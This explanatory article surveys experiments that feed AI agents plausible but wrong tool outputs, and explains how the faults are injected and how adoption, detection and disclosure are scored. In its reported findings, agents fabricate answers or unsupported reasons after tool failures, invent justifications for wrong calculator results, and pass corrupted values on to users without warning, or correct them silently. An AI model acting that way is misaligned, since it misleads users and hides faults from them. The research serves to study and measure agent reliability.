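# Experiments that feed AI agents silently wrong tool outputs

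## Tool calls and faults that give no error signal

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are programs it can call, such as a calculator, a web search, a database, a code runner, or sometimes a second language model that takes over part of the job. The agent bases its later steps on what these tools return. A tool that fails often returns an error message, but it can also produce a silent tool fault, which is a wrong answer in the same form as a correct one, with no error message. Since at least 2024, researchers have produced such faults on purpose, a method engineers call fault injection. They replace a tool's correct output with a plausible wrong one and record what the agent does next.

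### How a tool call works

The developer's application, not the model, runs the tools. It sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured piece of text with the tool's name and inputs, then stops. The application runs the tool with those inputs, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then writes an answer or another call, and the loop ends when it writes no more calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks this into five steps, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for the Claude models.

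Anthropic points out that Claude receives a tool's schema and result but never the code behind it. The result is typically a string. OpenAI leaves its format up to the developer and adds that the model will interpret it "as needed". To the model, then, a tool result is text in its input. The model can base its trust in that result only on the text itself, the tool's description, or what it has read and learned elsewhere.

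A failure that produces an error message is easy for a model to handle, because the message also reaches it as text. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather tool normally returns "15 degrees". When the weather service is down, the application returns a connection error with HTTP 500 (the code for an internal server failure) and can set a flag, `is_error`, to true. Claude then tells the user that the service is unavailable. If the call lacked a required input, the error message identifies the missing input, and Claude retries two or three times before apologising. A timeout, or a 404 for a page that does not exist, can reach the model in the same way.

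The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, marks tool errors with a flag called `isError`. According to the protocol's *Errors* page, a tool error is technically a successful message with this flag set to true. A programmer's code has to set the flag, and it can do so only for failures it catches.

### A wrong amount with the status "success"

Suppose an agent is calculating a refund in euros for a customer who paid 480 dollars. The user has specified a rate of 0.92 euros to the dollar, and the agent calls a currency converter. The correct result is 441.60 euros, but the converter returns `{"status": "success", "amount": 414.60, "currency": "EUR"}`.

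Two digits are swapped, but the format doesn't show it, because the amount is still a number with two decimals, in the right currency and of a believable size. An automatic check would not catch the error either. A tool's developer can attach an output schema, and the application should validate each return against it. The example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a weather tool to return numbers for temperature and humidity and a string for conditions. A check like that would accept both 414.60 and 441.60. The developer could add a minimum and a maximum, but any range wide enough for the amounts a converter handles would include the wrong figure.

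Only indirect checks remain. A rough estimate works here if the agent makes it carefully. Nine tenths of 480 is 432, and the rate is a little above nine tenths, so the result has to be more than 432. A looser estimate, "somewhat less than 480", would miss the error. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) points out that people make such estimates all the time. Someone who multiplies 120 by 131 on a calculator expects a result somewhere around 10,000 that ends in zero, without knowing the exact answer, 15,720.

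The agent can also call the converter again, but whether this helps depends on the fault. If the fault is one-off, the retry returns 441.60, which conflicts with the first result. If it is persistent, the retry returns 414.60 again, which looks like confirmation. The agent can also compare the result with other data in the run. For example, the converter may have turned 100 dollars into 92 euros a few steps earlier, or the order record may already list the price in euros. Such data is counterevidence, meaning information that the agent can see and that is sufficient to contradict the wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gives examples from simulated multi-step tasks: a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, a list missing an item it contained when last checked, and a stock symbol that belongs to a different company. Sun and colleagues add disagreement between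 two tools and a tool's own confidence score, though the score is useless when it is high for a wrong output.

All of these cues require the agent to compare the return with something else, whereas an error message only has to be read. Across 1,920 trials with six models, Kraishan found that agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure probably overstates how well they detected wrong values, since the same agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The explicit errors were of three sorts (a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed input) and called for quite different responses, yet the agents noticed all three at rates within one percentage point of each other, so they seem to have been reacting to the error message itself.

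*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) makes a tighter comparison by keeping the tool and the moment of the fault fixed and varying only what the tool returned. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. In one case, a file read returned half of the rows, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750 dollars. The gap between the two conditions varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 went from 0% under denials to 25% under partial data, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did badly under both (33% and 37%).

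*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper split when the tool's return contained no usable answer, for instance an account balance replaced by the word "[REDACTED]". This is an easier case than the 414.60 euros, because a redacted balance is visibly not a balance. The paper counts an answer as dishonest if it gives an unsupported value or a made-up reason for declining. With "status: error" and a deployment-style prompt, the model never answered dishonestly. With "status: ok" and a redacted value, it did so in 45.3% of cases. The status field alone may not explain the whole difference, because the rest of the return changed with it. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also no longer recent.

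### When a wrong return matters, and where it comes from

Tools are often slightly wrong without any harm, so a definition of a fault needs some tolerance. Sun and colleagues write $o$ for the tool's output, $o^*$ for the correct output, $d$ for the distance between them, and $\hat{y}$ for the agent's final result on the task. A fault is critical when the distance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, past which the result gets worse:

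$$d(o, o^*) > \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o) < s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o^*)$$

Here $s_{\text{task}}$ is whatever score measures success on the task. The paper's example of a fault is a household robot's object detector mistaking a tomato for an apple. This error ruins a task that involves the tomato, but misnaming the bread wouldn't matter because the task doesn't involve it.

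The threshold depends on the task, so the same return can fall on either side of it. If a tool returns 414.60 euros instead of 441.60, a refund based on that figure is 27 euros short, but an agent checking whether the purchase stayed under 500 euros still gets the right answer. Using a single distance as the threshold is also somewhat of a simplification. With a limit of 440 euros, a return of 439 is only 2.60 off but changes the answer from "over" to "under", whereas a return of 500 is off by almost 60 and changes nothing. Experiments therefore need to inject values that alter the outcome of the task, because otherwise accepting them does no harm. When the task is a single sum and the return is the answer, the injected value does this automatically.

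As for the origin of a wrong output, Sun and colleagues name three sources: the input $i$ that the tool received, the context $c$ in which it worked, and the tool $t_\theta$ itself. Each has its own tolerance, and if all three stay within theirs, so does the output:

$$d(i, i^*) < \epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c, c^*) < \epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t_\theta, t_{\theta^*}) < \epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o, o^*) < \epsilon$$

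The agent itself can supply a wrong input. If the input is malformed, such as "15 x 58" with the letter x where the calculator expects an asterisk, the tool usually returns an error. If the input is well formed but wrong, the tool processes it normally and returns a wrong result with no error. An agent that types 450 instead of 480 into a working currency converter gets back 414.00 euros, which is about as wrong as the figure in the example.

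Context causes errors when relevant facts are unavailable. A robot's planner cannot account for the contents of a closed cupboard, and a currency converter cannot apply the exchange rate from the day of purchase if the run contains no record that the shop refunds at that rate.

The last source of error is the tool itself, such as a search engine with gaps in its database, a speech recogniser that mistranscribes words, or a language model that gives an inaccurate account of a document in its input. Sun and colleagues expect such errors to spread as more tools are themselves trained models, which are inherently imperfect. Their catalogue of real-world tool errors lists none of this kind for calculators, which are normally reliable. Their experiments therefore use an artificially broken calculator, whose wrong results the models often copied. This setup is useful because the experimenter knows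 the right answer and can test whether the model can produce it too.

An agent that receives a faulty output has to detect that something is wrong and judge whether it matters, locate the source, and plan a recovery, either by repairing the input or context or by switching to a different tool. It can learn from a clear error message, such as "weather service not available", that the call failed, that the service is to blame, and that it should wait or look elsewhere. The figure of 414.60 euros provides none of this information. Even an agent that finds the figure too low must work out whether it sent the wrong amount or the converter miscalculated, and then decide whether to call again or do the multiplication itself. Most of the experiments concentrate on detection, because an agent cannot repair a fault it has not noticed.

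### The questions behind the experiments

How often an agent accepts a wrong value, how often it detects the error, and how often it tells the user are three separate questions. An agent that writes "the refund is 414.60 euros" has adopted the value. One that notes in its reasoning that the figure is below 432 has detected the fault, but it may still adopt the figure. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, studied 14 models and found agents that questioned a tool's output in their reasoning, even wrote down the correct value, and then gave the user the corrupted one without a warning.

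An agent can also fail to disclose a fault when its answer is right. It might correct the converter's output from 414.60 to 441.60 and get the refund right without telling the user, who goes on relying on a broken converter.

Many of the studies also compare reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer, with models that answer more directly. The results are mixed on whether the extra thinking helps. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models noticed fewer faults than the more direct models from the same families. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested fabricated more answers when they could not write out their reasoning.

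An agent that accepts a wrong tool output has not always made a mistake. Anthropic recommends tools for information such as current prices, today's weather or the contents of a database, and advises against them where the model can answer from its training alone. An agent that uses tools this way will often have no answer of its own to compare with the output. If a bank's database returns a balance of 4,182 euros when the true figure is 4,812, and nothing else in the run bears on the balance, the agent has no reason to object. If it objected anyway, it would have to object to every correct balance too. The agent in the refund example would be in a similar position if the converter looked up the exchange rate itself and returned only the amount. The 414.60 euros would then imply a rate of about 0.864, which is believable for the dollar.

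For this reason, Yang and colleagues do not treat adoption alone as proof of overreliance. They also ask each model the same questions without a tool and separately measure how often a wrong return displaces an answer the model had got right by itself, which they call the override rate. This rate is better evidence of overreliance, but deferring to the tool can still be reasonable. An item counts as known if the model answers it correctly in two of three attempts, and a model that is wrong one time in three has some reason to trust a code runner over itself.

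## How the wrong outputs are made and the agent's responses are scored

To test whether an agent would accept the wrong figure of 414.60 euros, an experimenter needs a working converter, a task the agent can do with it, and a way to change one number without the agent seeing the change. The application runs the tool and passes its result to the model, so a few lines of code there can replace 441.60 with 414.60 and leave the rest of the result unchanged. The experimenter then checks the log to confirm that the wrong figure reached the model, and compares the run with a clean run, in which the same agent does the same task with the correct figure.

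### Setting up the fault

The answer has to depend on the altered call. Many tasks can be solved in several ways, so an agent can avoid the fault by chance if it chooses another tool. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. Whichever tool in the group the agent calls first returns the wrong content, and the others work normally. Every model also receives the same prewritten return for a given task, so no model gets an easier fault than another. Faults are harder to standardize with a live search engine. In the search experiments of Yang and colleagues, agents wrote their own queries, so two models could see different pages even though the planted answer was the same.

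The clean run shows whether the agent can do the task. If the agent gets the refund wrong even with a working converter, a wrong refund in the faulty run may not be due to the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and gave each model the faulty version of a task only if it had first solved the correct version. For faults in shop orders, this left between 18 and 22 of the 30 cases, depending on the model. The drawback is that each model faces a slightly different set of cases, probably easier than the original 30.

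Changing only one value is simple when a tool returns a single number. A web search returns several results, each with a title, an address and an excerpt, and the right answer can appear in any of them. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite every passage that bore on the answer. They also edited web addresses that contained the right answer, and dropped results in which it still appeared. He and colleagues sometimes left a contradiction in place on purpose. One fault they introduced moves a booking's return flight to a date before the outbound flight and leaves the outbound date correct. An agent that accepts this booking has overlooked a contradiction within a single tool output. Nothing in the edited search results disagrees with the planted answer, so an agent that accepts them has, at most, trusted them over its own memory.

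### Kinds of alteration

The euro examples below continue the refund case. The flight change example comes from experiments by He and colleagues, and the rest come from experiments by Yang and colleagues.

| Alteration | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 441.60 euros becomes 414.60 | A careful estimate |
| Magnitude | 441.60 becomes 883.20 | A rough estimate |
| Sign | 441.60 becomes −441.60 | Knowing that a refund cannot be negative |
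| Confusable real value | Search results name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, as Germany's current one | Up-to-date knowledge |
| Unrelated value | Search results give "11" as the chancellor | Noticing that a number is not a person |
| Fictitious value | The chancellor is "Teslan Fengrave", or the year 1971 becomes 54543 | Knowing the answer, or for the year, common sense |
| False claim replacing a true one | A summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, says it uses convolution instead of attention | Knowing the paper |
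| False claim added to a true summary | The same summary is correct but adds that the paper showed the Transformer summarises documents well | Knowing the paper in detail, or reading it |
| Success message for a write that never happened | The tool returns "status: success" for a flight change, but the booking stays as it was | Reading the booking again |

Numbers are the easiest to alter, because a formula can do it. For their code executor, a tool that runs programs the agent writes, Yang and colleagues replaced each number $o$ in the output with

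$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100},$$

where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and sets the sign, $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and makes the number larger or smaller, and $p$ sets the size of the error. In the milder condition, $p$ lies between 1 and 100, so the number changes by a factor of 1.01 to 2. In the harsher one the factor is between about 2 and 101. The figure of 414.60 euros would be a mild case, with $d = -1$ and $p$ of about 6.5.

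A wrong value is plausible if it has the right type, a believable size and fits the surrounding text. It must also be wrong, which needs checking when the correct answer can be worded in several ways. Yang and colleagues compared each planted answer with the accepted variants of the correct one, and used a language model to check that invented names did not exist and fitted the context. Their altered summaries had to have five sentences, between 90 and 160 words, exactly one edit, and nearly all the content words of the original. They also read all 90 summaries. These checks show that the edits were made as intended, but are weaker evidence of how convincing they are. Asking people to tell altered returns from real ones could measure that.

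Some alterations are too obvious to test how models handle believable errors. Half of the mild numerical alterations reverse the sign, even when the task is to raise a positive number to a power, which cannot give a negative result. Models adopted sign-reversed results only about a quarter as often as the other mild ones, so the average for the mild condition depends heavily on how many sign reversals it includes. Experimenters studying believable errors should report the two groups separately, as Yang and colleagues do in their appendix.

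Text is harder to alter by formula. A language model can rewrite five search results in natural prose so that they all agree on a new answer, but it may leave a trace of the right answer or change something else. The checks on length, wording and leftover answers are meant to catch these errors. Prewritten returns, like those of Zhu and colleagues, avoid the risk of a bad edit during a run, but they only work when the experimenter knows in advance which calls the agent can make.

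### One-off and persistent faults

The right response depends on how long the fault lasts. Zhu and colleagues count a retry as recovery when the fault is one-off. When it is persistent, the agent has to switch to another tool or, if there is none, stop and report that it can't finish the task. A drawback of one-off faults is that an agent that calls every tool twice out of habit will get the right value without noticing the error.

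Yang and colleagues made the faults in all three of their tools persistent. The sub-agent, a second model that summarises documents for the main one, returns the same altered summary every time, and repeated searches return edited results. The code executor multiplies every number it prints by a factor that stays the same for a given problem. Rerunning a calculation therefore doesn't expose the fault, but an agent can still detect it by running a simple calculation with a known answer. If the factor were the one that turns 441.60 into 414.60, a program that prints 2 + 2 would return about 3.76.

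### Five replies to the wrong refund

Suppose the user asks for the refund and the converter returns 414.60 euros. The agent could reply in at least five ways, which differ in whether it adopts the value, whether it detects the fault, and whether it tells the user about the fault.

| Reply to the user | Adopted | Detected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The refund is 414.60 euros." | Yes | Only if its reasoning questions the figure | No |
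| "The refund is 441.60 euros." | No | Yes, if its reasoning or a new calculation shows it | No |
| "The refund is 441.60 euros. The converter returned 414.60, which doesn't match your rate." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The refund is 414.60 euros, but that looks low for a rate of 0.92." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't give you an amount, because the converter's result doesn't match your rate." | No | Yes | Yes |

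The second reply is the hardest to code. The agent may have spotted the error and corrected it, or it may have worked out the refund itself and ignored the converter. The reply is the same in both cases, so the coder has to look at the reasoning and the tool calls.

Yang and colleagues use a similar scheme for search answers. Each answer gets one of five labels: correct, adopting the wrong value, a blend of the right and wrong values, some other value, or no answer. A blend, such as "414.60 or 441.60 euros", does not count as adoption. A separate flag records whether the reply warns the user that the results are wrong, unverified or in conflict with something. Saying "according to the search results" or "approximately" is not enough.

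### The rates and their denominators

Call a run exposed if the wrong content reached the agent, and call an item known if the model answers it correctly without a tool. The two rates for acceptance are then

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{exposed runs that use the wrong content as fact}}{\text{exposed runs}}$$

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{exposed runs on known items that use the wrong content as fact}}{\text{exposed runs on known items}}$$

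Detection and disclosure have the same denominator as adoption:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{exposed runs that treat the wrong return as wrong}}{\text{exposed runs}}$$

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{exposed runs that tell the user about the problem}}{\text{exposed runs}}$$

False rejection needs clean runs, because it concerns correct returns:

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{clean runs that discard the correct return}}{\text{clean runs in which the correct return reached the agent}}$$

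In ten exposed runs of the refund task, for example, five agents might adopt the wrong value without comment, two correct it without comment, one correct it and say so, one adopt it with a warning, and one refuse and explain why. Adoption is then 6 out of 10 and disclosure 3 out of 10. Detection is 5 out of 10 if the records show that the two agents that silently corrected the value noticed the error and the five that silently adopted it did not.

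Some studies use different denominators. Yang and colleagues report warnings as a share of the runs in which the agent adopted the wrong value, which in the example would be 1 out of 6. That figure measures how often users who received a wrong answer also got a warning, but it leaves out runs in which the agent corrected the value or refused.

Detection is difficult to measure because it often happens in reasoning that researchers can't read. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and not for every reply. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a wrong code result in 214 runs, but a readable summary of its final reasoning existed for only three of them. A detection rate based on those three runs is almost no evidence of how often the model detected the error in the other 211.

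None of the four studies cited here calculates a false rejection rate as defined above. Yang and colleagues report the closest measure, accuracy when the tool's returns are correct. If a prompt makes a model more suspicious and this accuracy falls, the model has probably started to reject good results. But accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as a misread number, and it stays the same when an agent discards a correct return and reaches the same answer by itself.

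### Runs that should not count

A low adoption rate can mean that many agents never saw the wrong value. For search, Yang and colleagues exclude these runs. They check the text that the agent received, because a tool call alone doesn't prove exposure. For the code executor, they count every scheduled run. When they later collected new runs from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, it received no tool return in 52 of 300 clean runs. If it skipped the tool about as often when the results were wrong, its adoption rate among exposed runs must be higher than the published rate.

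Leaving out runs in which the agent never saw the wrong answer creates a different problem when researchers compare two conditions, because the agent's behaviour affects which questions are scored, and these can differ between conditions. Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to compare search results with what they already knew. The rate at which GPT-5.4-mini adopted the wrong answer appeared to fall from 72.0% to 56.1%. On the 316 questions for which the model saw the wrong answer under both prompts, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. Most of the apparent improvement came from 85 extra questions on which the model saw the wrong answer only under the new prompt and mostly did not adopt it.

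An agent can also receive a wrong value and never use it. He and colleagues define a dependent use as any message or action that relies on the affected fact, which excludes calls that only look the fact up. They found no dependent use in 5 of 96 runs with an altered shop order, and they report these runs separately because the runs don't show resistance to the fault.

Another weak point is that the agent may have had no means of checking an item. Calculating the override rate only on known items avoids this problem for arithmetic and settled facts, but not for the contents of a booking. He and colleagues included a case only if they could show that a series of ordinary tool calls would reveal the contradiction before the agent had to use the altered value. The contradicting information had to come from a source at least as authoritative as the altered one, concern the same booking or order,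 and be unaffected by the alteration. The agent could therefore always have checked, although many agents never made the necessary call or made it too late.

The instructions can also bias the result. The code-executor prompt in Yang and colleagues' experiments tells the model to use the tool to solve the problem, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to report what the tool returns.

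### What the final answer leaves out

Many studies score only the final answer, which is easy and often precise. For arithmetic, a short program can compare the agent's number with the correct number and the injected one. But if the answer contains the correct value, 441.60, the program records a success whether the converter worked or the agent corrected the converter's output without saying so.

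An agent's final answer may also not show that it adopted a fault. He and colleagues count a fault as adopted if the agent relies on it at any point. In 27 runs, the agent treated a flight change as done and only afterwards saw that the booking had not changed. It had dropped the claim by the end of 26 of those runs, so a scorer that reads only the last message would probably miss most of them.

Checking only the database can't always show whether the agent responded correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user wanted to return two orders. The agent passed the user to a human without calling the return tool, and the benchmark marked this as a success because its answer key expected the database to be unchanged. The same problem would arise if a tool falsely reported that it had changed a flight booking. The booking would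 be unchanged whether the agent told the user that the flight had been moved or admitted that the change had failed, so a person or an automated grader would have to read the reply.

### Checking the scorers against people

Another language model usually scores the agent's reply. Researchers give this judge the reply, the correct value and the wrong value injected into the tool output, and ask it to label the reply. To check the labels, they have people label a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's decisions.

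Yang and colleagues had three people label 200 search answers and took the majority label for each. The judge agreed with the majority on adoption in 197 cases, or 98.5%. Raw agreement can mislead, however, when one label is much more common than the other. Only 31 of the 200 answers adopted the wrong value, so a judge that never reported adoption would have agreed with the people 84.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

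$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge found adoption in 28 answers and the people found it in 31, so chance agreement is $0.14 \times 0.155 + 0.86 \times 0.845 \approx 0.748$. This gives a kappa of $(0.985 - 0.748)/(1 - 0.748) \approx 0.94$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. All three errors were adoptions that the judge missed, so the published search rates are, if anything, slightly too low.

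For summaries, the same procedure gave an agreement of 94.4% and a kappa of 0.84. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because Yang and colleagues left out 29 of the 155 summaries, to which the people had given three different labels. Those were presumably the hardest to judge.

Judging a whole run is harder than judging one answer. He and colleagues had three reviewers label 120 faulty runs without knowing which model had produced them, and a fourth person settled every disagreement, even when two of the three agreed. The reviewers rarely differed on whether an agent had adopted the fault (multi-rater kappa of 0.97). Model judges did much worse. Among faulty runs where the agent had not adopted the wrong value, one judge that had a description of the fault labelled 16 of 20 as adopting it. It made the same mistake in only 5 of 32 clean runs. Its labels seem to have depended more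 on whether a fault was present than on what the agent did with it, so a validation that used only clean runs as negative examples would have missed most of the problem.

Judges can also be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks of ordinary tool use, without injected faults, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them (18.5%). The benchmark with the highest rate of disagreement, LiveMCPBench (29 of 95 runs), uses a model judge that writes new marking criteria for each task every time it runs. Over 23 repetitions with the same agent, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from differences in the agent's behavior, so the judge's share is unknown. Fixed scoring programs also made mistakes. One marked a correct total of 708 dollars as wrong because its answer key included flights the user had asked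 to cancel.

Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest that a program should check everything it can, and that a judge should score only the rest and be unable to overrule the program. Scores from their own benchmark, which works this way, matched experts' judgments in 401 of 420 cases, though on different tasks from the ones they criticise. In the experiments with wrong tool outputs, a program would score adoption wherever the injected value is a number, and a judge would score disclosure.

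Detection would still depend on a judge's reading of the agent's reasoning. Yang and colleagues compared their judge with people on 394 reasoning texts. It found 98% of the passages in which the people saw the agent question a tool result, but about 16% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Its definition of questioning also included remarks about rounding and formatting. For both reasons, the published shares of agents that "noticed" a conflict are probably somewhat too high.

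## Calculator experiments with wrong results

Sun and colleagues presented their broken-calculator experiment in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini-1.5. Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

### Three hundred equations

A program generated 300 equations, each with three random whole numbers and two operations chosen from addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The numbers were between −20 and 20 in the easy equations, −100 and 100 in the medium ones, and −1,000 and 1,000 in the hard ones.

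The models never called a calculator. The prompt asked for the answer to an equation, told the model to refer to the tool output, and showed what looked like a finished call:

```
result = (2 + 3) * 5
result
21
```

It then asked for a "Thought" containing the model's reasoning, followed by an "Answer". In the version with a correct calculator, the last line was 25. In the broken version, Sun and colleagues replaced a digit (25 became 21), added or removed digits to change the number's size (205), or flipped the sign (−25).

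The models also attempted the equations without a tool, under three prompts. One asked only for the answer, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked for step-by-step reasoning and included five worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No tool, answer only | No tool, step by step | No tool, with examples | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
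| GPT-3.5 | 61.0 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 34.3 | 52.3 | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 62.0 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

With the broken calculator, every model scored below its best result without a tool. Sun and colleagues report a largest drop of 47%, which matches Command-R's 47.3 points, but their appendix shows that GPT-3.5 dropped 62.6 points.

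These falls somewhat overstate the effect of the wrong result. Four of the five best scores came from the prompt with worked examples, and the broken-calculator prompt had none. The step-by-step prompt is a fairer comparison because, like the broken-calculator prompt, it asked for reasoning and gave no examples. By that comparison, the wrong results still hurt every model, but they hurt the strongest ones much less. Scores fell by 57 points for GPT-3.5, 36 for Command-R, 19 for Command-R+, 13 for GPT-4 and 7 for Gemini-1.5.

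Models often copied the calculator's result and invented a justification for it. For the equation above, a model would write out working that ends in 21. The table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often models did this. GPT-3.5 got 77% of the equations wrong with the broken calculator, but some of those errors were probably its own miscalculations. Accuracy dropped sharply for all three kinds of alteration, except that GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 lost little accuracy when signs were flipped.

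### Warning the model

People trust a tool less once they know it can fail, so Sun and colleagues tested whether a warning would have the same effect on models. They tried three cues. The first was a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers", with a request to verify the output. The second added a confidence score between 0 and 1 to the disclaimer. The third was a checklist for verifying the sign, magnitude, last digit and all other digits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the broken calculator when the prompt included no worked examples and no request for step-by-step reasoning.

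| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 53 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 82 | 85 | 85 |
| Command-R | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Command-R+ | 57 | 76 | 79 | 81 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 84 | 90 | 76 | 87 |

The disclaimer alone raised GPT-3.5's score by 30 points and Command-R+'s by 19, but did not help Command-R. Command-R's weak arithmetic may be part of the reason, though it could solve about half of the equations by itself when it reasoned step by step.

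The other two cues contained information that a real agent wouldn't have. A calculator has no confidence score, so Sun and colleagues made one up from the number of characters by which the wrong result differed from the right one, which can't be computed without knowing the answer. The checklist was written to match the three alterations, but a developer usually can't predict how a tool will fail. Even so, neither cue was consistently better than the plain disclaimer, and the confidence score lowered Gemini-1.5's accuracy.

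Worked examples sometimes made the warning almost unnecessary. When the prompt included them and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 87% with no warning and 89% with the disclaimer. But with the same kind of prompt, Command-R scored 11% with no warning and 53% with the confidence score.

### Accepting or rejecting a result

To answer correctly with a broken calculator, a model has to detect the wrong result and then correct it. Sun and colleagues tested detection separately by asking the models only to accept or reject each result. They mixed the 300 wrong results with 300 correct ones, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

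The balanced design also makes it possible to work out a minimum for how many wrong results each model rejected. Let $r$ be the share of wrong results that the model rejects and $c$ the share of correct results that it accepts. The share of correct decisions, $a$, is the average of the two, and $c$ can't be more than 1, so

$$a = \frac{r + c}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; r \geq 2a - 1.$$

The table compares this minimum with the models' accuracy, both in percent, when they had to give the answer. The prompts again contained no worked examples and no request for step-by-step reasoning.

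| Model | Correct answers, broken calculator | Correct decisions | Wrong results rejected (minimum) | Correct decisions with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 79 | 58 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 92 | 84 | 95 |
| Command-R | 16 | 62 | 24 | 64 |
| Command-R+ | 57 | 83 | 66 | 89 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 94 |

GPT-3.5 rejected at least 58% of the wrong results, but when the prompt asked for an answer to the same equations, it got only 23% right. The model solved 80% of the equations step by step without a tool, so lack of skill doesn't explain the gap. Sun and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty detecting a faulty output and overriding it at the same time.

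Two other differences between the tasks probably contributed. First, rejecting a result can take less work than solving the equation. A model can tell that (2 + 3) × 5 isn't −25 without calculating the answer, because the product of positive numbers can't be negative. The larger models rejected most of the wrong results even on equations they couldn't solve alone. Second, asking a model to "accept or reject" a result hints that it might be wrong, which the original prompt didn't do.

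Without a warning, the two smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, erred mostly by accepting wrong results. With a warning, they erred heavily towards rejection, including of many correct results. The larger models made both kinds of error at similar rates. A warning probably makes a model more likely to reject any result without improving its arithmetic. A model that can check the sum would then mostly reject wrong results, while a weaker one would also reject more correct ones. Command-R's scores fit this explanation, because the disclaimer improved its decisions by only two points.

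Step-by-step reasoning also led to false rejections. Models sometimes miscopied a number from the equation and then rejected the tool's correct result because it didn't match their own answer. Sun and colleagues suggest having the model solve the equation first and compare its answer with the tool's in a second call, but they did not test this.

### A household robot's own errors

The calculator's errors were artificial, so Sun and colleagues also studied two tools that make mistakes without fault injection. They used ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows household instructions, such as putting a cooked apple in the sink. The robot's control system, FILM, includes both tools: an object detector that lists what the camera sees and an action planner that chooses the next move.

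GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, which can both read images, judged 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs. For each one, they received the camera image, the state of the task and the tool's output, and had to accept or reject the output. They were supposed to reject any planned action that would fail, such as moving forward into an obstacle. They were also supposed to reject detector mistakes about objects the task required, but accept harmless ones.

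Sun and colleagues scored the decisions with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of cases needing a flag that got one). GPT-4o's best F1 was 60 on the planner and 69 on the detector, and Gemini's was 65 and 67. These scores are modest. If half of the outputs were bad, for example, a model that rejected everything would have an F1 of 67 for rejections.

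The hard part of the detector task was judging whether an error mattered. The models rejected many outputs with only harmless mistakes, and they did especially badly on outputs with no mistakes. For the planner, a checklist of common failures raised Gemini's F1 from 49 to 63 when Gemini didn't reason step by step. The confidence score helped less, perhaps because it was just the success rate of the robot's last five actions.

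Some planner cases may have been impossible to judge. The simulator can block the robot from putting an object on a surface that it classifies as cluttered, even when the image shows enough room. All the cases came from a single robot system.

### Agents that call the calculator themselves

In all of these tests, the prompt already contained the tool's output. This gave every model the same evidence but ruled out most of what an agent could do about a suspicious result. The model couldn't call the calculator again, test it on a sum with a known answer or switch to another tool. It also couldn't choose to work without the calculator or send it the wrong input, because the prompt already included a correct call. Each prompt contained only one calculation, so there were no earlier results to affect the model's trust and no later steps that could expose the error. The scores don't measure how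 often an agent would use a tool, retry it or recover from a fault.

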